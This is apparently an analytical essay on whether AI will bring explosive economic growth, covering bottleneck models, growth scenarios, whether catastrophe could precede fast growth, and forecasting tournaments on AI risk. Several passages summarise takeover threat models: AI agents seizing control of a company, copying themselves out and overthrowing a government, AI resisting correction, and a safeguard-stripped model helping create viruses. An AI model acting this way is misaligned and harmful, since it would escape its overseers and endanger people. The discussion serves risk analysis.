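Several things could still keep automated research slow. Some experiments have to happen one after another, and adding researchers cannot speed them up. AI may need data that only comes from people using new products. Faster invention also means that rivals replace each new product sooner, which makes inventing less profitable. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone has uncertain effects, while automating production would speed up growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

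### What the remaining human work does to output

The main argument against explosive growth is that bottlenecks would limit it. Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) applied to AI an old observation by the economist William Baumol that industries that become more productive often shrink as a share of the economy, because their products get cheap. Growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

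Take an economy in which half the output comes from tasks that AI can automate and half from tasks that need people. How much the human half matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of task can make up for less of another. At σ = ½, output is

*Y* = 2 / (1/*X* + 1/*H*),

where *X* is the amount of automated work and *H* the amount of human work. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If AI does ten times as much of its half, output rises to 1.82. If it does a hundred times as much, output rises to 1.98. Even an infinite amount only doubles output, because the human half has not changed. Spread over 15 years, a doubling adds about 4.7% a year to ordinary growth, and then the boost ends.

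For any σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate the gain from infinite productivity in some tasks as

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where *s* is those tasks' share of total costs before automation. The table gives the gain in output, followed by the annual growth this would add over 15 years.

| Share of costs that AI takes over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ of 1 or more |
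|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times (2.0%) | 2 times (4.7%) | 8 times (15%) | No limit |
| 90% | 2.7 times (6.8%) | 10 times (17%) | 1,000 times (58%) | No limit |
| 99% | 7.2 times (14%) | 100 times (36%) | 1 million times (151%) | No limit |

Once σ is above 1, no task is essential. At σ = 2, making the automated half ten times as productive multiplies output by 4.3, and making it a hundred times as productive multiplies it by 30. At lower values of σ, a smaller human share also makes the gains larger. Two people who accept the bottleneck argument could therefore expect extra growth as different as 2% and 36% a year, depending on σ and on how much work they think humans will still do.

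The formula also leaves out the other work that people can do when AI takes over their tasks. Suppose these people made up half the workforce and were as good at the remaining human tasks as those already doing them. *H* would double, so at σ = ½ output would quadruple, adding 9.7% a year over 15 years. That assumption is optimistic, since few software engineers could quickly become nurses or electricians, but assuming that nobody ever changes jobs is too pessimistic.

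Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. At that value, they calculate, even infinitely productive software would raise American GDP by less than 1%, because software is only about 2% of it. This is a useful correction for people who infer an economic boom from AI's success at coding, but it doesn't cover AI that uses its coding ability to automate other work.

### How fast the bottlenecks give way

Growth also depends on how quickly the share of tasks done by people shrinks. To study how this happened in the past, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate when machines took over each one. From these dates, they calculate that machines' productivity at a given task has improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If machines had done only the tasks they did in 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its growth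 in total factor productivity (TFP) up to 2023, even with the machines improving at those tasks.

They then simulated future growth in a March 2026 version of the paper, which they call preliminary. If machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches almost 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

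Much of this difference comes from one input, the yearly improvement of machines relative to people, which is 3.6 points in the slow simulation and 9.5 in the fast one. The slow simulation's figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of past automation, and falls to 0.1 if that estimate is twice the true pace. The fast simulation's problem is that it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, well above actual American growth since then.

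The feedback in these simulations has a strength Φ. Growth settles down if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. Φ is 0.95 in the slow simulation, so a small change to the inputs could push it past the threshold, but this would make little difference for a long time. In a simplified version of the model, output becomes infinite after

1 / ((Φ − 1) × *g*) years,

where *g* is the initial growth rate. With Φ at 2.06 and growth at 4.2%, that takes 23 years, though the full model takes about 40. With Φ at 1.1 and growth at 2%, it takes 500 years. An economist can accept that growth will explode in the mathematical sense and still expect an ordinary century.

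Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses matrix inversion to explain the delay. Computers can invert a matrix (a large table of numbers) almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates only after machines take over the vast majority of such steps. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) agrees that bottlenecks explain much of the divide, but argues that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the Bayesian Investor blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mostly because they think automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. By the time that post appeared in July, Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario had growth of 13% by 2040.

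Epoch AI's GATE model also includes bottlenecks but gives far faster growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. At GATE's σ of about 0.6, the bottleneck formula gives a 73% gain from automating 30% of costs, which is enough for three years of 20% growth if the gain all comes at once. At Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the gain would be only 17%. The gap between the models therefore comes from both σ and the speed of automation.

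GATE is a poor guide to when fast growth would happen. In its default version, growth is 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and the optimal investment in AI is $25 trillion in 2025 alone. The model also assumes that firms use AI for a task as soon as AI can do it. Potlogea and Ho added three obstacles: companies that capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation will go, and workers who cannot switch tasks. With these obstacles, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks. This is decent evidence that bottlenecks do not rule out very fast growth. It is much weaker evidence of how likely such growth is, because the model still leaves out slow adoption and the difficulty of building robots.

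### Acemoglu's estimate, two years later

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate avoids most of this theory. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which says that when a task gets cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by roughly the saving multiplied by the task's share of total costs. For AI, this gives

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of costs × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks worth automating × saving in labour costs.

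Acemoglu multiplied inputs of about 0.57, 0.20, 0.23 and 0.27 to get 0.71% over ten years. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of them and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's rate.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach for three scenarios, which the Anthropic Institute published in September. The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate on every input but reaches the same productivity gain by 2030 instead of after ten years. The scenario figures below are for the start of 2030.

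| | Acemoglu, over ten years | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 23% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving where AI does the work | 27% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | Under +2% | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

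Progress since 2024 has most weakened Acemoglu's 20% limit on the share of the economy's work that AI would reach, which he based on GPT-4. By late 2025, people were already making significant use of AI for tasks that make up 14% of the economy's work, according to Korinek and colleagues' conservative measure. The 20% limit could hold until the mid-2030s only if AI's reach stopped growing almost immediately.

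Acemoglu's other inputs have held up better. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 firms used AI for only about 10% of the work it could affect, less than half Acemoglu's figure of 23%. Savings in trials and at leading firms are around 26% to 36%, so his figure of 27% is at the low end. An analysis of conversations with Anthropic's Claude implies savings of about 80%, but people choose to bring Claude the jobs it is good at, and Korinek and colleagues start from much lower figures. Acemoglu also left out AI's effect on research, which could matter more than any of the inputs he included.

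### What 15% growth by 2030 would take

The extreme scenario assumes that AI can affect two and a half times as much work as in the modest one, that firms use it for three times as much of that work, and that the gain on each task (in logarithms) is 2.7 times as large. Multiplied together, these three differences make the productivity gain about 20 times as large. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but firms adopted it only as widely as in the modest one, Hulten's formula would give a TFP gain of about 5% instead of 13%. Korinek told Michigan Public (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026) that AI won't have an economic impact if it can do amazing things "but nobody uses it".

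More than half of the extra output in the extreme scenario comes from investment rather than higher productivity. By 2030 there is 56% more capital than there would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues admit that they let capital grow faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build within a year or two.

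The research loop adds almost nothing to growth in these scenarios. Even in the extreme one, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take years to accumulate. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plainer account of the work, says self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario. But the model assumes the gains from self-improvement, so it can show what would happen to the economy if AI improved that quickly, but not whether it will. Its authors attach no probability to any scenario. They also assume no rapid progress in robotics, though such progress would make growth faster.

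The result still shows that double-digit growth does not require AI to do everything. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of the economy's tasks, all of them cognitive. The elasticity, σ, matters less than it does in the long run because it is 0.5 and most human work remains. A much longer simulation would have to account for the shrinking number of cognitive tasks left to automate.

### Moll and Imas's five conditions

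In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) agree that AI's capabilities are exploding but consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They have placed a bet on a related question. Their baseline is growth of around 4% to 5%, which they call massive. They recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before naming a growth rate. Incomes would double in that time at 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, people would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30.

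They list five conditions that would all have to hold for double-digit growth:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and causes an explosion in technology.

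The condition about spending is the bottleneck argument applied to consumers. When AI makes legal advice nearly free, people may spend the savings on childcare, live music or houses in good locations, which AI cannot easily supply. GDP growth then depends increasingly on those slower-growing industries. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a preference for human services a weak objection if AI can flexibly replace people across most kinds of work. They are right that a small human sector would still allow enormous growth elsewhere, but a sector that is small today can take a large share of spending once everything else is cheap.

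In the extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. Someone has to buy the extra output, so owners of capital would have to spend or invest nearly all of the gain, and the model assumes that they do. It has no mechanism by which job losses could reduce spending and cause a recession.

Explosive growth would not require all of these conditions, however. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that cheap AI workers could produce 30% growth without any technical progress, so an explosion in technology is unnecessary in principle. Korinek and colleagues get 15.4% without automating physical work and with hardly any feedback from research. Cyberattacks would have to cost the United States around 5% of GDP, or more than $1.5 trillion, to cut growth from 15% to 10% in one year. The conditions about automation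 and spending matter most to the argument, and they make a strong case against expecting explosive growth by default.

Regulation is not on the list, but it could also prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think this would require lasting coordination between countries, because any country that allowed rapid automation would gain so much from it.

### What data could settle it

Most of these disagreements are about quantities that somebody could measure:

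| Quantity | Values in use | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti); 0.5 (Korinek and colleagues); about 0.6 (Potlogea and Ho) | How spending on a task changes after AI makes it cheaper |
| Share of costs that stays human | 0% to 3% in the long run (Jones and Tonetti) | Wages paid for work that firms still cannot hand to AI or robots, after several years of trying |
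| Adoption | About 10% of suitable work in mid-2026; 20% to 60% by 2030 (Korinek and colleagues) | Surveys that count pieces of work done with AI instead of firms that use it |
| Return to research effort (*r*) | A third for the whole economy; above 1 for AI software (Trammell and Korinek) | Progress per unit of staff time and computing power as AI takes over research |
| Cost of an AI worker | $15,000 (Erdil and Besiroglu) | The full price of a year's finished work, including checking and robot hardware |

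The elasticity, σ, is the most valuable of these to measure because small differences in it have large effects. In Korinek and colleagues' model, a task's share of total spending is proportional to its price raised to the power 1 − σ. If AI halves the price of translation, for example, translation's share of spending should fall by 29% when σ is 0.5 and by 38% when it is 0.3. If σ is 1.5, the share should rise by 41%, because customers buy so much more of it.

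Estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1, partly because they come from broad groups of occupations. σ may also change over time. Trammell and Korinek note that energy is hard to replace in the short run but becomes much easier to replace as people redesign machines and buildings. A low σ measured in the first years of AI could therefore make the bottlenecks look more permanent than they are.

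How much firms use AI matters as well as how many use it. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers. Korinek and colleagues estimate adoption at 10% because firms that have adopted AI still use it for only a few tasks and some of the time. Nobody yet measures that figure directly. In the extreme scenario, adoption is six times as high.

National statistics show no explosive growth so far. Trammell and Korinek updated tests by the economist William Nordhaus to 2025 and found that growth was not rising, that information technology was not taking over the capital stock, and that capital's share of income had risen only modestly. These results suggest that an explosion driven by ordinary investment has not begun. They are weaker evidence about one that starts with automated research, because AI could improve rapidly inside a few laboratories before it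 had much effect on the national accounts.

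## Whether catastrophe could come without fast growth first

Economists have mostly forecast growth, and people often take a forecast of ordinary growth as reassurance about catastrophe too. The reasoning is that AI able to kill billions of people would first be able to transform the economy, so growth of 2% or 3% a year means the danger is still far off. Call growth fast if it passes 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and slow otherwise. Of the three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, only the extreme one is fast. Then

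P(catastrophe) = P(fast) × P(catastrophe | fast) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe | slow),

where the vertical bar means "assuming".

A confident forecast of slow growth makes P(fast) small but leaves open the last factor, the risk of catastrophe under slow growth. Suppose two economists both give fast growth a 5% chance over the next ten years and think it would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe. If one puts the risk under slow growth at 0.1% and the other puts it at 9%, their total risks are 1.6% and 10%, a sixfold difference even though they agree about growth. The higher total is Hubinger's minimum.

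The reassuring conclusion therefore needs the risk under slow growth to be close to zero, which depends on three claims:

- AI capable enough to be dangerous would first be useful across the economy.
- Its usefulness would show up in GDP.
- The rise in GDP would come early enough for people to respond.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* defines transformative AI by its economic impact, because productivity growth "almost definitionally captures when a new technology efficiently performs useful work". The AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano used to expect a long economic run-up. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that he thought world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double within four years before it ever doubled within one. That means several years of growth averaging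 about 19% a year. He reasoned that anyone who can build a remarkable machine could have built a slightly less remarkable one earlier, and that people would have paid for that one too.

Christiano now sees a serious risk that AI will take over too soon for fast economic growth to come first. In November 2026 he told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk of AI taking over within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thinks superintelligence has about a one-in-three chance of arriving within that year if developers do not slow down.

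### Why dangerous abilities might come first

Kokotajlo made the fullest argument against the reassuring view in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, written in December 2020, more than four years before *AI 2027*. He argues that forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, which could come years before anyone dies.

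Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of new AI abilities, each after a delay. The point of no return comes first if

*t*ₚ + *d*ₚ < *t*₉ + *d*₉,

where *t*ₚ is the date when AI gains the abilities that lead to it and *d*ₚ is how long they take to have that effect. *t*₉ and *d*₉ are the same quantities for growth. Anyone who expects growth to come first needs a view on all four.

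Kokotajlo gives reasons why AI could take longer to speed up growth than to cause a catastrophe. Companies have to design products, test them and build factories, often against established competitors. Conquest can be quicker, as when Cortés took Mexico in two years. Governments in a new cold war might also keep their best AI to themselves and off the market.

High running costs could also allow a catastrophe to come before fast growth. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs $1 million a day to run and is the real power behind a political faction. A government could easily afford that. In another of his scenarios, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or $20 million for a 2,000-hour working year. Hardly any employer would use it, because that is more than a thousand times the $15,000 that Erdil and Besiroglu assume for an AI worker.

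He also cites European colonization as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forum version of the essay, objected that population growth was already accelerating by 1700. The commenter put the rate at 0.18% a year, which was too slow for almost anyone alive then to notice. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies, and he thinks the point of no return could also come years after growth takes off.

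In his essay, he considers the objection that AI should gain some economically useful ability before it can cause a catastrophe, because there are many more ways to be useful than to cause one. He replies that faster growth might require AI to automate about 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI could plausibly cause a point of no return. The 30% figure is a guess. His reply works if the dangerous skills are ordinary cognitive ones, such as persuasion or hacking, but not if a takeover depends on skills that AI masters last, such as running mines and chip factories without people.

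Ege Erdil has a different reason to expect growth first. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* quotes him arguing that the important feedback loops run through broad automation, chip production and reinvestment. On that view, AI cannot become overwhelmingly capable until the economy has grown enough to supply it. The alternative is a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves enormously on a fixed stock of chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Even Erdil's estimate leaves a substantial chance of a huge leap in capability without an economic boom first.

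In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises how Christiano thinks such a leap could end. A swarm of AI agents inside a company gains control of it and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then take over internet infrastructure and overthrow the American government, and none of these steps requires the company to sell anything.

### How little an ordinary growth figure reveals

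Bottlenecks weaken the claim that dangerous AI would show up in GDP. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, AI that was infinitely good at tasks making up 30% of costs would raise output by 17%. Spread over a decade, that would add only about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth.

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the economists' median growth forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030 were only 1.3 percentage points apart, so actual growth would be a weak signal of which was happening. If errors in such forecasts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, then by Bayes' rule, growth of 2.5% should lower the economists' average probability of rapid progress from 14% to about 13%. For someone who expects rapid progress to bring growth of 15%, the same figure would almost rule out rapid progress.

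An economist who expects strong bottlenecks can't treat slow growth as good evidence that AI is still weak. Moll and Imas are consistent on this point, since they think an explosion in capabilities is already happening and still expect single-digit growth. If the cyberattacks they warn about did serious damage, growth would fall even as AI became more dangerous.

GDP can also stay ordinary through enormous technical change because of how statisticians construct it. As Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains, real consumption growth is

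*g* = Σ σᵢ*g*ᵢ,

where *g*ᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good *i* and σᵢ is its share of spending (not the elasticity of substitution). In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and its quantity grows 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and performances grow 1% a year. People have just as much food as before and music as well, so they are better off. But as food becomes abundant, they spend more of their money on music, and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

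In a more extreme example, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but growth never changes, because by then people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, and readers spend their money on new books.

Trammell still thinks full automation would probably bring explosive growth. He gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently holds growth below ten times today's rate. If nothing does, a one-in-four chance that full automation still leaves measured growth below that rate brings the total to one half. But ten times today's rate is more than 20% a year, which would be obvious to everyone. His argument is a good reason not to conclude from several decades of modest growth that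 the technology is weak. Slow adoption and secrecy inside laboratories probably matter more for warnings over the next few years.

### Whether a warning would leave time

Kokotajlo describes one scenario in which companies take years to deploy new technology, and better AI arrives in the meantime. World growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period of 30% growth in between, and by then the point of no return has already passed.

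GDP would give even less warning on the timescales Christiano discusses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away. The United States publishes GDP growth quarterly, so three months would bring only one new quarter's figure. Christiano also told Patel that companies' risk assessments are probably not mature enough for them to notice things going wrong in time. Even if they did notice and delayed deployment, their security is too weak to stop a rival from stealing the system.

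But people can be alarmed without any change in GDP. In the same Kokotajlo scenario, profitable applications of weaker AI and several smaller failures have already frightened everyone. Coxon's resignation reached a mass audience in 2026, when growth was ordinary. Some kind of warning is therefore more plausible than a warning from GDP.

### Physical bottlenecks on a takeover

A better reply from economists is that the bottlenecks slowing production would also slow an AI's acquisition of physical power. The AI would need electricity, chips, spare parts and machines to make them, and if it killed the people who supply these things too early, it would soon stop working. On the AI-risk side, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* supports this point. Many routes to a takeover require new physical infrastructure under AI control, so faster industrial growth would, other things equal, allow an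 earlier takeover. By the same logic, slower growth would delay one. In *AI 2027*, the AI likewise waits until robots can replace human workers before it kills anyone.

The AI Futures Project doubts that such limits would last. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that calculations about what it can't do will be irrelevant. Supporting that prediction requires an argument about factories and power stations as well as software.

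A more basic weakness of the economists' reply is that it mainly concerns when people would die. An AI that already controlled a government could use existing factories, workers and armies, and people might permanently lose power while the economy grew at 2%. The reply is a strong argument against the sudden appearance of a robot army, but a much weaker one against takeover by manipulation. It is also a weak argument against the risk that a person uses AI to make a biological weapon, because a pathogen spreads without new factories and the attacker may not care about surviving.

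### Smith's doubts about the intelligence explosion

The economics writer Noah Smith is increasingly sceptical that the debate should centre on an intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, November 2026), he writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improving AI is near and whether to slow down to prevent it.

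He summarises that debate fairly. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that AI automates only short pieces of research, and that each further gain needs far more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more. METR's estimates for Anthropic support the other side, as does Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.

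The danger Smith considers most urgent does not depend on who is right. *Here's how we're all going to die* (Smith, 2026) describes an angry teenager in 2029 who asks an AI model to help create deadly viruses. The model is not at the frontier, and somebody has removed its safeguards. It does what its user wants, so the scenario involves no takeover or misalignment. The model may be widely useful before the attack, so the first of the three claims could hold, but the catastrophe would not require an economic boom.

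Experts disagree about how realistic the threat of AI-engineered bioweapons is. In *AI biosecurity*, Smith and Naam (2026) quote the scientist Sam Rodriques, who objects to describing such weapons as the literal end of the world and expects much larger benefits from medicine. Kevin Esvelt of MIT replies that if one scientist can't see a way to do it, that doesn't mean nobody could, though he concedes that any particular design might fail. Smith and Naam point out that AI has repeatedly surprised experts in other fields, especially mathematics. This is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence about biology, where a design has to work in living things.

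Smith has a good case against treating the intelligence explosion as the only question, but the case for ignoring it is weaker. The model in his story is far better than the best models of 2027, so slower progress at the frontier would probably also delay the danger he fears. And a takeover of the kind Christiano describes depends heavily on how fast AI can improve itself.

### The four combinations

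| Growth and outcome | How it could happen | Who comes closest | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth, no catastrophe | Bottlenecks hold back both output and AI's power | Cowen; Narayanan and Kapoor | AI research slows without more chips; safeguards keep working as models improve |
| Slow growth, catastrophe | AI takes control from inside a company or government, or somebody misuses it | Christiano and Kokotajlo on takeover; Smith on pathogens | Research accelerates inside laboratories while output does not; AI gives real help in serious attacks |
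| Fast growth, no catastrophe | AI and robots replace workers, and people stay in control | Erdil; Korinek, if AI is well aligned | Robot production and energy use surge; people can still correct or shut down the systems |
| Fast growth, catastrophe | A boom gives misaligned AI its own factories and weapons | Christiano's earlier view; Korinek, if AI is misaligned | The same surge, but systems resist correction and industry needs fewer and fewer people |

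The table shows the outcomes each person's argument stresses, but most of these people give some probability to all four. Jones belongs in both slow-growth rows for the next few decades. Jones (2026), in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, argues that weak links will delay AI's effects on growth, but also that possible catastrophes from cyberattacks, biological agents and autonomous weapons deserve serious attention. He finished the paper before Anthropic approached him about a job. The LEAP experts also gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progress is slow.

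*AI 2027* fits two rows, depending on whether the catastrophe is dated from the loss of control or from the deaths. In its scenario, humans lose control before the robot economy takes off, and most of them die afterward. Kokotajlo told Patel that he expects misaligned AI to be in charge in a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially, but he does not expect everyone to be dead by then. For anyone hoping to prevent the deaths, the date when humans lose control matters more.

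GDP could eventually distinguish fast growth from slow, but it can't show whether people are still in control. A bet that pays out on either a boom or a collapse wouldn't show which one had happened. The most useful early measurement is probably how quickly AI research advances inside a company when its stock of chips stays the same. If progress soon slows, that would support Erdil's view and make a takeover without an economic boom less likely. If progress keeps accelerating, ordinary economic growth would be little reason to think a takeover is unlikely.

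Physical measures would help with tracking the later stages. Trammell suggests energy consumption as an index of how fast civilisation is using up resources, and a robot build-up large enough to replace human workers would noticeably raise electricity use. Kokotajlo thinks the market value of leading AI companies is a significantly better indicator than world GDP. He would also watch for small failures that people can learn from, and track how many projects share the lead, how much their systems differ and how widely people understand the risk, all of which directly affect whether anyone could respond in time.

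## Forecasting tournaments and structured debate as tests

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, and nobody would survive to check it if it came true. To work around this, the Forecasting Research Institute has paid forecasters to predict one another's answers, had people who disagree argue for weeks with moderators present, and asked both sides which events before 2030 would change their minds. These methods can show whether people keep their forecasts after hearing the best opposing arguments, and whether the two sides disagree about anything that the next few years will settle, but they can't show who is right about 2100.

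In FRI's two main studies the sceptics are mostly superforecasters, so the results are only indirect evidence about economists.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts, although the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Most of the experts worked on AI or other threats to humanity at universities, research laboratories and think tanks. The tournament had 59 questions, some about the next few years and others about the end of the century.

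Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. FRI next put the two groups into mixed teams, and in the final stage each team could read another team's reasoning. Because FRI recorded forecasts along the way, it could see whether people changed their minds after talking to their own group or only after talking to the other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and it treats the results as the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe.

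FRI paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. It also gave prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so a persuasive but misleading argument should have earned nothing. But for a question about 2100, FRI couldn't tell whether an argument had made its readers more accurate, so it needed a substitute for the actual outcome.

### Paying people to predict one another

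For dates after 2030, FRI instead used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes as challenging top forecasters to predict each other's judgments. Each participant gave their own probability and also predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say.

Suppose Anna thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100. She predicts that the median superforecaster will say 1% and the median expert 5%. Ben thinks the chance is 0.5% and predicts medians of 0.5% and 3%. The actual medians are 0.38% and 3%. Anna's predictions miss by 0.62 and 2 percentage points, while Ben's miss by 0.12 and zero, so Ben gets the better score. FRI can pay him straight away, without knowing whose estimate of the extinction risk is closer to the truth.

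Reciprocal scoring assumes that if the members of a group are careful and have all seen the same evidence, a good way to predict their median forecast is to work out what the evidence supports. People who predict others' forecasts well also tend to do well on short-range questions, though nobody knows whether this holds over several decades. The method can also expose people who wrongly assume that others share their views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that strong AI-risk proponents overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

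Scoring people on how well they predict each other's forecasts can reward conformity. Suppose everyone has read a survey that put the risk at 5%. Each person expects the others to stay close to 5%, so predicting 5% earns the best score whatever the true risk is. Someone who finds a good argument for 20% can use it to improve their score only if the others will find it convincing too. This was a practical concern in the XPT, because the background material on AI extinction listed seven earlier estimates and four of them were exactly 5%.

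FRI gave dissenters some protection by collecting personal forecasts separately. Anna can report 10% without lowering her reciprocal score, as long as she knows that others disagree with her. But the reciprocal score doesn't penalise a careless personal forecast either.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak evidence for the sceptics. Superforecasters did better than experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Among the experts alone, the better predictors also gave lower probabilities,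 which is somewhat better evidence, though an expert who already thinks like a superforecaster will find superforecasters easier to predict.

### What the tournament found

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The table also shows the forecasts for all causes combined and for very fast economic growth.

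| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| World output grows more than 15% in some year | 25% | 2.5% | 10 |

In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to do the same for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests that part of the disagreement is about how dangerous the world is in general, which new facts about AI would not settle.

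Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction so that the two groups would converge on good forecasts. After months of discussion they had not converged, and on growth they had moved further apart. Superforecasters lowered their probability of a year of growth above 15% from 5% to 2.5%, while experts stayed at 25%.

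The participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run questions, so it is hard to use early results to judge which group is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much the forecasts depend on when AGI arrives. FRI asked participants to suppose that by 2070 there was AI that could fully replace human labour cheaply or had a comparably profound effect. On this assumption, the superforecasters who answered put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1%, compared with 0.225% without it. The experts, fewer than 25 of them, went from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was therefore still six times as high when both groups assumed AGI by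 2070.

FRI also asked them to estimate the risk of extinction if growth exceeded 15% in some year by 2070. The superforecasters again said 1%, but the experts said only 3%. Assuming such growth more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate and raised the experts' by half. The survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had, and medians from such a small group of experts are rough.

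### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

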